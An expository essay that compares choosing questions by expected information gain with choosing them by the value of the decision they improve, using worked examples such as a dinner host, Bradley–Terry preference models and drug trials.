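# Learning what people want: choosing questions for their information or for the decision they improve

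## Two ways to choose which question to ask

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. A travel agent does it by showing a client two itineraries and asking which one appeals more. AI companies do it on a large scale by paying people to compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. People tire and their time costs money, so whoever runs the process can ask only a limited number of questions and has to choose which ones. Statisticians treat that choice as a case of experimental design, the study of which data to collect. In this framework, a question to a person and a measurement in a laboratory are both *queries*, which the learner can choose but whose answers the learner does not yet know.

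There are two standard ways to rank questions. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment that most reduces uncertainty about the unknown. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer instead valued an experiment by how much it improves the decision that follows. The two methods often lead to the same question, but they can also rank questions very differently.

### Beliefs, losses and actions

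Call the unknown θ (theta). It might be a single fact, such as whether a guest has an allergy, or a long list of numbers describing how much a traveller cares about price, comfort and speed. The learner starts with a *prior*, p(θ), which gives a probability to each possible value of θ before anyone has answered anything. The learner also needs a *likelihood*, p(y | θ, q): the probability of hearing answer y to query q if the truth were θ. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call the likelihood a simulator, which is a helpful way to think of it, because the learner uses it to play through possible answers before asking. When a real answer arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

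p(θ | y, q) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ, q)

The updated probability of each θ is its prior probability times the probability of the answer given that θ, rescaled so that the updated probabilities sum to one.

The usual measure of how uncertain a set of beliefs is comes from information theory. It is the *Shannon entropy*,

H(θ) = − Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

where the sum runs over all values of θ and the unit is the bit. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.469 bits, and certainty has none. Only the probabilities enter the formula. An even chance between tea and coffee comes to 1 bit, and so does an even chance between recovery and death.

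To choose an action, the learner needs a *decision loss*, L(a, θ), which measures how bad action a is when the truth is θ. (Economists usually work with utility, which is the loss with its sign reversed, and the example below does the same because it is easier to read.) Losses can be lopsided. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) gives the example of safety-critical work, where an engineer may want to penalise an optimistic prediction more than a pessimistic one. The *Bayes act* is the action with the lowest expected loss under the learner's current beliefs, though it can still turn out badly.

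### Two scores for a query

Lindley's criterion is the *expected information gain*, or EIG, the expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E( H(θ | y, q) )

Here E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how probable the learner thinks each one is. A particular answer can raise the entropy, as when a surprising test result moves a doctor from near-certainty to an even split, but the average entropy after an answer is never higher than the entropy before it.

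The same quantity has a second form, in which the entropies belong to the answer:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − E( H(y | θ, q) )

H(y | q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew θ, which is the noise in the answer. The two forms agree because information is symmetrical. On average, learning y reduces uncertainty about θ by as much as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y. The second form shows that a good question, by this measure, is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but somebody who knew θ could. A guest's choice between two identical plates is unpredictable but gives the host no information, since both terms equal 1 bit. The second form is also more practical, because it measures uncertainty about the answer, which takes only two values in a comparison, rather than about θ,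 which may have dozens of dimensions.

The decision-based criterion starts from the *Bayes risk* of a query:

R(q) = E( minₐ E( L(a, θ) | y, q ) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out. For each possible answer, the learner works out the posterior, finds the Bayes act and notes its expected loss; R(q) is the average of those losses over the answers. The *value of information* is the improvement over deciding now:

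VOI(q) = minₐ E( L(a, θ) ) − R(q)

A query has zero value if the learner would take the same action whatever the answer, even if the answer would greatly change the learner's beliefs. The value cannot be negative as long as the same learner both asks and acts, and has the right model of the answers, because the learner can always ignore the answer.

In this form both scores are *myopic*, meaning they rate each query as if it were the last. This is not a flaw when only one question can be asked.

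### A host with one question

A host is about to serve a guest a drink and a dish, and has time to ask one question. The host could ask "Tea or coffee?" The host thinks the guest is equally likely to prefer either, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Or the host could ask "Do you have a nut allergy?" The host puts the chance of an allergy at 10%. A nut dish is worth 10 to a guest without the allergy and −100 to a guest with it, and a safe dish is worth 0 to either. The guest answers truthfully, and taste in drinks is independent of allergies.

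If the host asks nothing, they have to guess the drink, which has an expected worth of 0.5. The nut dish has an expected worth of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the host serves the safe dish, which is worth 0. The evening's total expected worth is 0.5.

After the drink question, the host is certain to pour the right drink, which is worth 1. The host has learned nothing about nuts and serves the safe dish again, so the total is 1. The question has added 0.5 and removed one bit of uncertainty.

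When asked the allergy question, the guest says no nine times in ten and gets the nut dish, worth 10. One time in ten the guest says yes and gets the safe dish. The dish is therefore worth 9 on average, and the drink is still a guess worth 0.5, so the total is 9.5 and the question has added 9. Its information gain is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits.

| Query | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Total expected utility |
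|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Tea or coffee?" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Nut allergy?" | 0.469 | 9 | 9.5 |

A host who maximises information therefore asks about the drink and gives up 8.5 units of expected utility. The entropy formula does not use the numbers 10 and −100, so they cannot affect the ranking.

Like the stakes, the prior affects the two scores differently. The allergy question is most informative when the chance of an allergy is 50%; it then carries 1 bit and is worth 5. It is worth most, about 9.1, when the chance is 1 in 11, although it then carries only 0.44 bits. At that chance, the nut dish and the safe dish have the same expected utility. Below it, the host would serve nuts without asking, and the question is useful because it can identify the rare guest whom they would hurt. Even at a 1% chance of allergy, when the answer carries 0.08 bits and is almost certain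 to be "no", the question is worth 1, twice as much as the drink question.

A defender of information gain can reply that this host measured information about the wrong thing. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the θ in the formula can be almost any quantity of interest, including a future prediction or the location of a function's optimum. A host who sought information only about which dish to serve would score the drink question at 0 bits and correctly ask about nuts. But to pick this target, the host had to know from the payoffs that the dish mattered more than the drink.

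### A model of how people compare things

The guest in the example never misspeaks. Real people give different answers to the same comparison on different days, especially when the options are close, and a learner needs a likelihood that allows for it. The standard choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that a person attaches to two options, then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

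Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its use in wine tasting, animal behaviour, educational assessment and the development of language models. The paper also gives the model as a ratio, in which each option has a positive strength and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

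The model makes strong assumptions about people. One is that odds multiply: if someone prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Another is that only differences in reward matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how likely each answer is, so no number of comparisons can reveal the overall level of reward. This does no harm when the decision is a choice among the things compared.

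In many applications the reward is a weighted sum of features, and θ is the list of weights. The learner then learns from a comparison only about features on which the two options differ. If a robot shows its owner two ways of carrying a cup of coffee, and both pass equally close to the laptop, the answer gives no information about how much the owner minds coffee being carried near the laptop.

Noise of this kind lowers both scores, though not by the same proportion. Suppose the guest gets a reward of 1 from the preferred drink and 0 from the other, and answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The guest then names the preferred drink only 73% of the time. The host's uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit, but 0.84 bits of that is noise, so the question's information gain drops by 84%, from 1 bit to 0.16. Its value drops by 54%, from 0.5 to 0.23, since the host pours whatever the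 guest names and is right 73% of the time. So noisier answers to one of two questions can reverse their ranking, even when the payoffs and the prior stay the same.

### Scarce answers

If the host could ask both questions, the evening would be worth 10 in either order, and it wouldn't matter which came first. The choice matters because the number of questions is limited, especially when people have to answer them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models from people's comparisons, puts the cost of collecting such data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver over six weeks. Lambert describes the resulting data as sparse relative to the complexity of what it represents. Learning which pairs of responses to send to people for comparison is thus a research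 problem in its own right, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats it as one, on the grounds that some pairs matter more than others.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), simulated people demonstrated a task to a robot arm and then answered comparisons, which the robot chose by information gain under a Bradley–Terry likelihood. People who demonstrate a task attend to some features and neglect others; someone showing how to carry a mug may keep it clear of the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that takes its prior from the demonstrations starts with false beliefs about the neglected features and uses its first questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues made the prior flat on those features instead, so the robot asked about them from the start. The change beat the standard method by up to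 30.8% when queries were few. The experiment shows how much the prior can matter with so few answers, but it does not favour either school, because both versions ranked queries by information gain.

### Where the two schools part

In the dinner example, even a supporter of information gain who knew the payoffs would ask about nuts. The two sides disagree about how often a learner is as well placed as the host, who knows the loss, makes the decision themselves and can rely on the model of the guest's answers.

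To define a loss, the host could put numbers on a good meal and an allergic reaction. A company that collects comparisons to train a general-purpose assistant cannot list the decisions the assistant will face, let alone assign losses to their outcomes. Information gain is attractive here because it does not require a loss. But Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) show in *Action-BED* that maximising information gain about θ is equivalent to preparing for the specific task of reporting a full probability distribution over θ, with a logarithmic penalty for putting low probability on the truth. They argue that information gain is therefore not neutral, because a learner who uses it has implicitly chosen that loss. The mathematics is right, but it gives little help to a learner who does not know which loss to use instead.

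The minimum in the Bayes risk assumes that the learner will take the Bayes act after getting the answer. Often somebody else decides, as when a company runs a drug trial and a regulator rules on it. If the host only passes messages to a cook who has already chosen the safe dish, the allergy question is worth nothing and the drink question is better. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that under some decision rules, more informative data make the outcome worse on average. This is a problem for value of information when it is computed as though the learner decides, and also for choosing questions by their information, because the proof covers entropy too.

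Information gain and value of information both depend on the likelihood, the remaining point of dispute, because both average over answers generated by the learner's own model. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) constructs a case in which a learner with a misspecified model chooses experiments by information gain and repeats the same one forever. The experiment that would expose the mistake looks like pure noise under the faulty model, so its information gain is zero. Its value of information would also be zero, because the result would not change the learner's beliefs or, therefore, its action.

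The two schools differ in how much a false answer can hurt them. A learner that chooses questions for their value tends to ask those that decide a high-stakes action, where a wrong answer does the most damage. Suppose that half of all guests with a nut allergy deny it out of politeness, and the host believes them. The allergy question is then worth 4.5 to the host on average, instead of the calculated 9.5. That is a large error, but the question is still worth much more than the drink question, which is worth 1. More than 85% of allergic guests would have to hide their allergy before the drink question became the better choice.

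## The case for maximising information

Supporters of information gain have in mind cases where the person choosing the questions can't say numerically how bad each mistake would be. The host at the dinner could do this, but a scientist studying how the body clears a new drug usually can't, because doctors, regulators and other scientists will use the result for purposes that nobody has settled yet. Supporters also have a theorem that derives their criterion from the decision theory their critics use.

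### Experiments that aim at knowledge

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Shannon's measure of uncertainty to experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure depends on the prior, which represents what the scientist already knows, so an experiment that is informative to a novice can give an expert almost no information.

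Lindley contrasted his approach with that of the statistician David Blackwell, by whose standard one experiment beats another only if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, including the drink question and the allergy question, since each is better for some host. Information gain can rank any two experiments once the scientist has a prior. If the experiments differ in cost, *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* suggests subtracting the cost from the information, but the scientist must then set a price per bit, which means judging what the knowledge is worth.

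Lindley did not derive his measure from decision theory, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design*. This left a gap in the argument, because his stated aim of gaining knowledge does not by itself justify choosing Shannon's entropy over variance or the many other measures of uncertainty.

### Bernardo's derivation

José Bernardo, a student of Lindley's, filled the gap by showing that maximising information can be a special case of maximising expected utility. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) accepted the orthodox rule that a scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but changed what counts as the final action. The scientist reports a probability distribution g over θ, rather than choosing a treatment or pouring a drink, and receives a score u(g, θ) that depends on the report and the true value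 of θ.

Bernardo required the score to be *proper*, which means that a scientist who believes p should expect the best score from reporting p. If every other report has a worse expected score, the score is *strictly proper*. Some natural scores are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely, and reports a chance of g, expects a score of 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g), or 0.3 + 0.4g. This is highest at g = 1, so the forecaster should feign certainty. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster expects 0.7 log g + 0.3 log(1 − g), which is highest at the honest report of 0.7.

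He also required the score to be *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the scientist reported for the true value of θ (or the probability density, if θ is continuous). It doesn't matter how the scientist spread the remaining probability over false values.

Together with smoothness, these conditions leave almost no choice. Suppose θ can take the values θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on. Locality means that the score, when θᵢ is true, is some function fᵢ(gᵢ) of the probability reported for θᵢ. The scientist picks the report that maximises Σ pᵢ fᵢ(gᵢ), with the reported probabilities adding up to one. At the best report, shifting a sliver of probability from one value to another cannot help, so pᵢ fᵢ′(gᵢ) must be the same for every i. Since honesty pays, the best report is g = p. Hence

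p₁ f₁′(p₁) = p₂ f₂′(p₂) = p₃ f₃′(p₃) = …

whatever the scientist believes. Now hold p₂ fixed and vary p₁, letting p₃ absorb the difference. The second term does not move, so p₁ f₁′(p₁) cannot move either and must equal a constant, A. Then f₁′(x) = A/x, and integration gives

u(g, θ) = A log g(θ) + B(θ),

where A is positive and B is any function of the truth alone. The argument needs a third value to absorb the difference, and *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) gives the same condition. For a single yes-or-no unknown, the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no", so every score is local and the logarithm has no special claim.

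The last step brings in the experiment. An honest scientist with beliefs p expects a score of −A × H(p), plus the average of B. The expected improvement from asking query q is therefore

A × [H(θ) − E( H(θ | y, q) )] = A × EIG(q).

The B terms cancel because the scientist's beliefs after the answer, averaged over possible answers, equal the beliefs before it. Rossa and colleagues rely on this equivalence between expected information gain and the value of information for somebody who reports a distribution g and whose loss is −log g(θ). In the dinner example, a host who reports a 10% chance of an allergy expects a score of −0.469 with base-2 logarithms. After a truthful answer, the host can report certainty and score 0. The gain of 0.469 is the question's information in bits.

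Including the stakes in B would not change which question the host should ask. The host could set B to −100 whenever the guest is allergic, but that penalty would apply whatever the host reported, so no question could reduce it. A cannot vary with the truth, because the score would then reward misreporting. If the logarithmic score counted ten times as much when the guest was allergic, a host who thought an allergy 10% likely would expect the best score from reporting 53%.

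### Results with many possible users

Bernardo turned to this reporting problem because scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results and cannot reasonably be expected to have one. Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, agree that a utility made for each application would be ideal. One way to get it is to ask the experimenter to state preferences over combinations of designs, data and true values, but they say this is rarely feasible.

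Bernardo argues in *Bayesian Statistics* that decision theory applies even when nobody is making a decision, because an inference is worth making for the help it may eventually give someone who has to decide. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Frank Ramsey: arsenic is poisonous because it may kill someone, even if this particular lump never has. Bernardo also summarises the axioms of rational choice as requiring a bounded utility, which is hard to reconcile with a logarithmic score that falls to minus infinity when a report gives the truth zero probability. This matters little in practice for choosing experiments, since an honest scientist never gives zero probability to a value they consider possible.

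A full distribution is also useful when several users have different losses. A regulator and a doctor who accept the scientist's model can each apply their own loss to the same posterior and find their own Bayes act, which they could not do from a single best estimate. This supports publishing the whole distribution, but does not by itself show that the scientist should choose experiments by their information.

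That step can be made exact for a yes-or-no unknown. Suppose each user acts if the probability of "yes" exceeds a personal threshold c. The user's loss is 1 − c from failing to act when the answer is "yes", and c from acting when it is "no". These losses make c the right threshold. If we add up the value of a question over all users, weighting those with threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), the total is exactly the expected information gain, measured with natural logarithms. The weights are largest for thresholds near 0 and 1, so users who act on a faint suspicion count heavily, as do those who wait until they are almost certain.

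Information gain is thus the value of a question to a particular, fairly broad population of users. But every user has the same amount at stake, because the two costs always add up to 1. The stakes differ in the dinner example, where the two possible mistakes about the dish cost 10 and 100, and the two about the drink cost 1 each. The argument from unknown uses is therefore strong when a scientist has no reason to think that errors about one unknown will harm people more than errors about another. A scientist who studies a drug's taste and its effect on the heart does have such a reason, even without knowing who the users will be.

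### Units and unrelated questions

Another advantage of information gain is that it does not depend on how the scientist expresses the unknown θ, since, as Huan and colleagues note, it stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of θ. Squared error, the most common loss in statistics, lacks this property. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, calls it "hardly acceptable by the scientific community" that under squared error the best estimate of a quantity's logarithm is not the logarithm of its best estimate.

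The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two questions. Suppose a pollutant's concentration is equally likely to be 0.001, 1 or 100 milligrams per litre. One test shows whether it is the lowest value, and another shows whether it is the highest. If errors are measured in milligrams per litre, the second test is far better, because the only doubt it can leave is between 0.001 and 1. If they are measured in powers of ten, the three values are −3, 0 and 2, and the first test is better, because it can leave a gap of only 2, whereas the second can leave a gap of 3. Each test carries 0.918 bits on either scale, so the information criterion ranks them equally. That is a good reason to use the criterion for a chemist with no view on whether errors matter in milligrams or in ratios, but a chemist checking compliance with a legal limit already has a view, and the criterion does not take it into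 account.

With the logarithmic score, the value of a question also doesn't depend on what the host knows about unrelated matters. Suppose tastes and allergies are independent, and the host reports probabilities for all four combinations of drink and allergy but earns a Brier score instead, which penalises the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth. This score is strictly proper too, but the allergy question adds 0.09 to the host's expected score if asked first and 0.18 if the host already knows the guest's drink. With the logarithmic score it adds 0.469 either way. Bernardo attributes this kind of additivity to the fact that logarithms turn products into sums, and independent probabilities multiply.

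### Does it matter how near a wrong belief is?

Locality is the hardest of Bernardo's conditions to defend. Even an admiring essay with the same title as his paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, concedes that locality is harder to motivate than properness.

Suppose, for example, that two forecasters each give the home team a 50% chance of winning a football match, and it wins. The first had given a draw 40% and an away win 10%, while the second had given a draw 10% and an away win 40%. A local score treats the two forecasts as equally good. Many people feel that the first was better, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. The ranked probability score, a popular measure that compares running totals of the probabilities, gives the first forecaster a penalty of 0.26 and the second a penalty of 0.41. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019)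 traces the dispute to 1970, when Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein recommended scores that take the distance between outcomes into account.

Information has the same limitation as a measure for choosing questions. Suppose a patient's correct dose is equally likely to be 10, 11, 100 or 110 milligrams. One test separates the two low doses from the two high ones, and another separates 10 and 100 from 11 and 110. Both tests provide exactly 1 bit of information, but the expected squared error of the best estimate is about 13 after the first and about 2,240 after the second.

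Bernardo defended local scores by arguing that a judge of a scientist's final conclusions should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also favours local scores because it seems unreasonable for other features of a forecast to matter, though it concedes that the definition of locality does not settle the question. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* agrees, arguing that sensitivity to distance adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring.

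The pollutant example offers a better defence. Rewarding nearness requires choosing a scale, and that choice can determine which test scores higher. If a scientist has no reason to prefer one scale, a score that ignores distance at least avoids an arbitrary choice. But the relevant scale is clear for the nurse who has to measure out the dose, and a method that rates the two tests equally is a bad one for that purpose.

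Requiring locality also prevents a scientist from treating some errors as worse than others, which a score can do while still rewarding honesty. For example, we could add to the ordinary logarithmic score for the host's full report nine times the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the guest's true allergy status. The host still gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Asking about the drink now raises the expected score by 1 and asking about the allergy raises it by 4.69, so the host asks about nuts. But this score is not local, because if the guest is allergic and prefers tea, it depends partly on the probability that the host gave to "allergic and prefers coffee".

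Bernardo did give the scientist one way to express priorities. Huan and colleagues note that his original target was a function of the parameters, so it could leave some of them out. They illustrate how much the target matters with an example in which a substance spreads from an unknown source in a square region, a current carries it towards one corner, and a scientist can place one sensor. The best positions for locating the source lie about a fifth of the square's width from its centre, but they are markedly different if the goal is to predict the later concentration at a particular spot. Choosing a target lets the scientist specify which quantities matter, but not which errors about them are worst.

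### What another score would recommend

The uniqueness of the logarithm also depends on a strict reading of "local". Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, let the score use the slope, curvature and higher derivatives of the reported density at the truth. They found a large class of further proper scores, whose highest derivative is always of even order. The best known is the Hyvärinen score. For a single continuous unknown, its penalty is

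S(g, θ) = (log g)″(θ) + ½ [(log g)′(θ)]²,

where the dashes denote derivatives. Multiplying g by a constant leaves the penalty unchanged, so, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes, one can compute it without working out the factor that makes the density integrate to one. That factor is often expensive to find.

When Prangle and colleagues use this score in Bernardo's reporting problem, the scientist should maximise what they call *Fisher information gain*. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible answers change when a parameter changes. The criterion sums this over the parameters and averages it over the prior. It is often quick to calculate, but maximising it can lead to strange experiments. Some of their designs made every observation at a single point in time, which gave precise information about one combination of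 parameters but not the others.

The cause is easiest to see when beliefs follow a bell curve. Let τ be its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Apart from a constant, an honest report has an expected value of ½ log τ under the logarithmic score and ½ τ under the Hyvärinen score. Doubling the precision is always worth half a bit under the logarithmic score. Under the Hyvärinen score, going from 100 to 200 is worth a hundred times as much as going from 1 to 2, so a scientist with several unknowns does best to devote all the measurements to whichever parameter they reveal most sharply. Overstall (2020) showed in *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* that, in the extreme case, the chosen design can leave some parameters non-identifiable, so that even unlimited data from it could not tell certain values apart. The recommended design can also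 change when the scientist relabels the parameters.

Prangle and colleagues fixed the method by adding an imaginary adversary. After the scientist chooses a design, the adversary picks the linear relabelling of the parameters that makes the design look worst, within limits that stop it from inflating the units. The scientist does best by maximising the determinant of the average information matrix, a form of D-optimal design, which favours designs that are informative about all the parameters jointly. In a simulated drug study, this approach gave a sensible design at least ten times faster than competing methods. Under the logarithmic score, the same designs are best with or without the adversary.

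This is good evidence for the logarithm as a general-purpose score, since the main local alternative had to be modified to gain a protection that the logarithm already had. But it is not evidence that a general-purpose score should replace the loss of a known decision, because neither method was compared with such a loss.

### From experiments to machine learning

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still uses the logarithmic score to justify expected information gain, and describes the criterion as widely adopted. One of the best-known machine learning methods derived from this criterion is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). BALD chooses which examples a person should label next. It scores each example by the second form of the information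 formula, so it favours those on which plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions.

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods, some of them decision-theoretic. On average over the classification experiments, every other method needed more labelled examples to reach the same accuracy. BALD also clearly beat random selection on three preference tasks, though the researchers had converted these from ordinary numerical datasets and no person stated a preference. They measured accuracy over a whole test set, where every mistake counts the same. This is close to the situation for which Lindley designed his measure.

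## The case for maximising the value of the decision

By 1972 Lindley had moved from information gain to treating the choice of an experiment as one more decision, using a method that Raiffa and Schlaifer had set out in 1961. People usually collect data because they have to do something afterwards, so supporters of this method judge a question by the action it leads to.

### Working backwards from the action

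The argument has two stages, which the learner works through in reverse order. The learner first finds the best action after each possible answer, and then averages over the answers to get the worth of the query:

U(q) = E( maxₐ E( u(a, θ, q, y) | y, q ) )

The best query is the one with the highest U(q). U(q) is the Bayes risk with its sign reversed, except that the utility u may also depend on the query and the answer, so the learner can include the downside of asking. If the allergy question reduced utility by 2 because it spoiled the mood at dinner, its net benefit would still be 7.

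Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, present Lindley's version of the argument in this form. They point out that it requires averaging over data nobody has seen, which Bayesians otherwise avoid. A Bayesian who already has data conditions on them and ignores what else might have happened. Before the experiment there are no data to condition on, so the usual rule of averaging over whatever is unknown applies to the data as well.

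The argument needs few assumptions. A learner who chooses actions by expected utility, and expects to keep doing so, must rank queries by U(q) to be consistent with their own preferences. *Sequential Decisions* gives a related theorem that waiting for the result of a free experiment is strictly better than deciding now if the result might change the decision.

Before a drug trial starts, somebody has to decide whether to measure the drug's effect on blood pressure or on the liver, and that choice depends on what the results are for. Lindley (1977) argued in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision* that a statistician can work out the posterior without thinking about decisions, because every decision that depends on θ needs the same posterior. But that argument is about data already collected, not about which data to collect. In the same paper, Lindley held that people make inferential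 statements "because of their potential value in action".

### A framework for the field

Statisticians already had a list of design criteria named by letters, such as A-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the estimates, and D-optimality. Chaloner and Verdinelli showed that many of these follow from particular utilities. In a linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, for example, maximising expected information gain means maximising

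det(nM + R),

where nM is the information matrix of the n planned observations and R represents what the prior already contributes. This is a Bayesian form of D-optimal design. A different utility, based on a quadratic score for the reported distribution, leads to the same design. Some of the lettered criteria have no utility behind them at all.

The practical advice is to settle the purpose first and derive the criterion from it. One of their examples is a study in which a researcher gave horses a drug and took blood samples at 18 times. The purpose of such a study can be to estimate the total exposure to the drug, the peak concentration or when the peak comes. Samples near the expected peak help estimate the peak concentration, but total exposure also depends on how slowly the drug disappears afterwards. A researcher told only to learn the parameters wouldn't know which of these to favour.

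The theory was well ahead of practice. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one true case study in which someone had formally applied Bayesian ideas to the design of a scientific experiment before running it.

### How many patients?

The two approaches directly conflicted over how to choose the size of a study, which *Sample size*, a textbook chapter, calls one of the most common decisions in statistical practice. In a 1997 paper in *The Statistician*, Lindley proposed choosing the sample size by expected utility, which means balancing the losses from a bad decision against the cost of the experiment. Joseph and Wolfson (1997) defended interval-based rules in *Interval-Based Versus Decision Theoretic Criteria for the Choice of Sample Size*, and Adcock (1997) also commented on Lindley's paper in *The choice of sample size and the method of expected utility*.

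Under an interval-based rule, the scientist chooses the smallest sample that gives a certain precision, such as 95% probability on an interval of a given length. Suppose a drug's effect on blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scientist wants to know the average effect to within 2 points either way. If the prior is vague, that takes about (1.96 × 10 / 2)² = 96 patients.

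A scientist who uses expected utility needs two prices instead. If each point of squared error costs k and each patient costs c, the expected cost of a study with n patients is 100k/n + cn, which is lowest at n = 10√(k/c). This is again 96 patients if k is about 92 times c, but the two rules give different answers when circumstances change. If patients become four times as expensive, the utility rule halves the study to 48 patients, while the interval rule keeps it at 96. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval rule gives 384 patients and the utility rule gives 192, because precision now costs more and the scientist should buy less of it.

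A doctor may find the interval rule much easier to use, because it requires naming a useful precision rather than saying how many patients a squared error is worth. But someone who picks the 2 points without considering the cost of the study may end up with one that is far too big or too small. *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* similarly criticises the conventional error rates in medicine. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that matters, regardless of the consequences of either mistake. The paper instead derives the size of a trial from the treatment's expected net benefit to society.

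### When is a copy close enough?

A year after the exchange, Lindley considered a problem in which a test and a decision analysis give different answers. A regulator must decide whether a generic drug is *bioequivalent* to the brand-name original, meaning that the two behave nearly alike in the body. The unknown θ is the difference between their average measurements, and the regulator tolerates a difference of up to 1 in either direction, on a suitable scale. The standard procedure allows at most a 5% chance of accepting a generic that is not bioequivalent.

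Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objected that the regulator has to act, so the analysis should include a loss. His example for the loss from accepting the generic, compared with rejecting it, was

L(θ) = 0.95 − exp(−θ²/19.5).

The loss from accepting the generic is −0.05 (a small gain) if the drugs are identical, zero at the limits of tolerance, and close to 0.95 if they are very different. Accepting a very bad copy is therefore 19 times as serious as rejecting a perfect one. The regulator accepts the generic if the expected loss is negative. If the trial leaves a standard deviation of 0.2 around the estimated difference, the regulator accepts under Lindley's rule when the estimate is between −0.98 and 0.98. Under the standard test, the estimate must be between −0.66 and 0.66.

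The gap arises because the two losses differ sharply just beyond the limit. Lindley showed that, in a reasonably precise trial, the standard test amounts to minimising a loss that jumps from −0.05 to 0.95 as the difference passes 1. At a true difference of 1.2, that loss is 0.95 and the smooth loss is 0.02. If the estimate is 0.9, there is a 31% chance that the true difference is over the limit. A regulator with the smooth loss still accepts, because any excess is probably small.

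The example shows that a regulator who uses a test still has a loss, and that leaving it unwritten makes it harder to criticise. It does not prove that the standard test is too strict. Lindley suspected that the smooth loss was too lenient and preferred something in between, but he left the choice to the drug companies and the regulator.

The loss also affects how much data the regulator should want. Lindley suggested a neutral prior that gives the generic an even chance of being bioequivalent. With that prior, a trial that reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 achieves about 95% of the value of perfect knowledge under the smooth loss, but only about 62% under the loss that jumps. A regulator whose loss jumps at the limit therefore has much more reason to pay for a larger trial, even though any given trial provides the same number of bits under either loss.

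### Questions that are worth nothing on their own

A learner who ranks questions by their value can find that every available question scores zero. Suppose the learner must choose between A and B, and believes there is a 0.8 probability that A is right. Choosing correctly is worth 1. The learner can ask for opinions, each independently correct 70% of the time.

If the learner asks for one opinion and it favours B, the probability that A is right drops from 0.8 to 0.63. The learner still chooses A, as they would have without asking, so the question has a value of 0 even though it carries 0.077 bits of information. With two opinions, there is a 17% chance that both favour B. The probability that A is right then drops to 0.42, and the learner switches to B. This possibility raises the chance of choosing correctly from 0.8 to 0.826, so two opinions are worth 0.026.

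| Opinions | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Value per opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.026 | 0.0130 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.047 | 0.0157 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.063 | 0.0158 |
| 5 | 0.306 | 0.081 | 0.0162 |
| 6 | 0.348 | 0.092 | 0.0154 |

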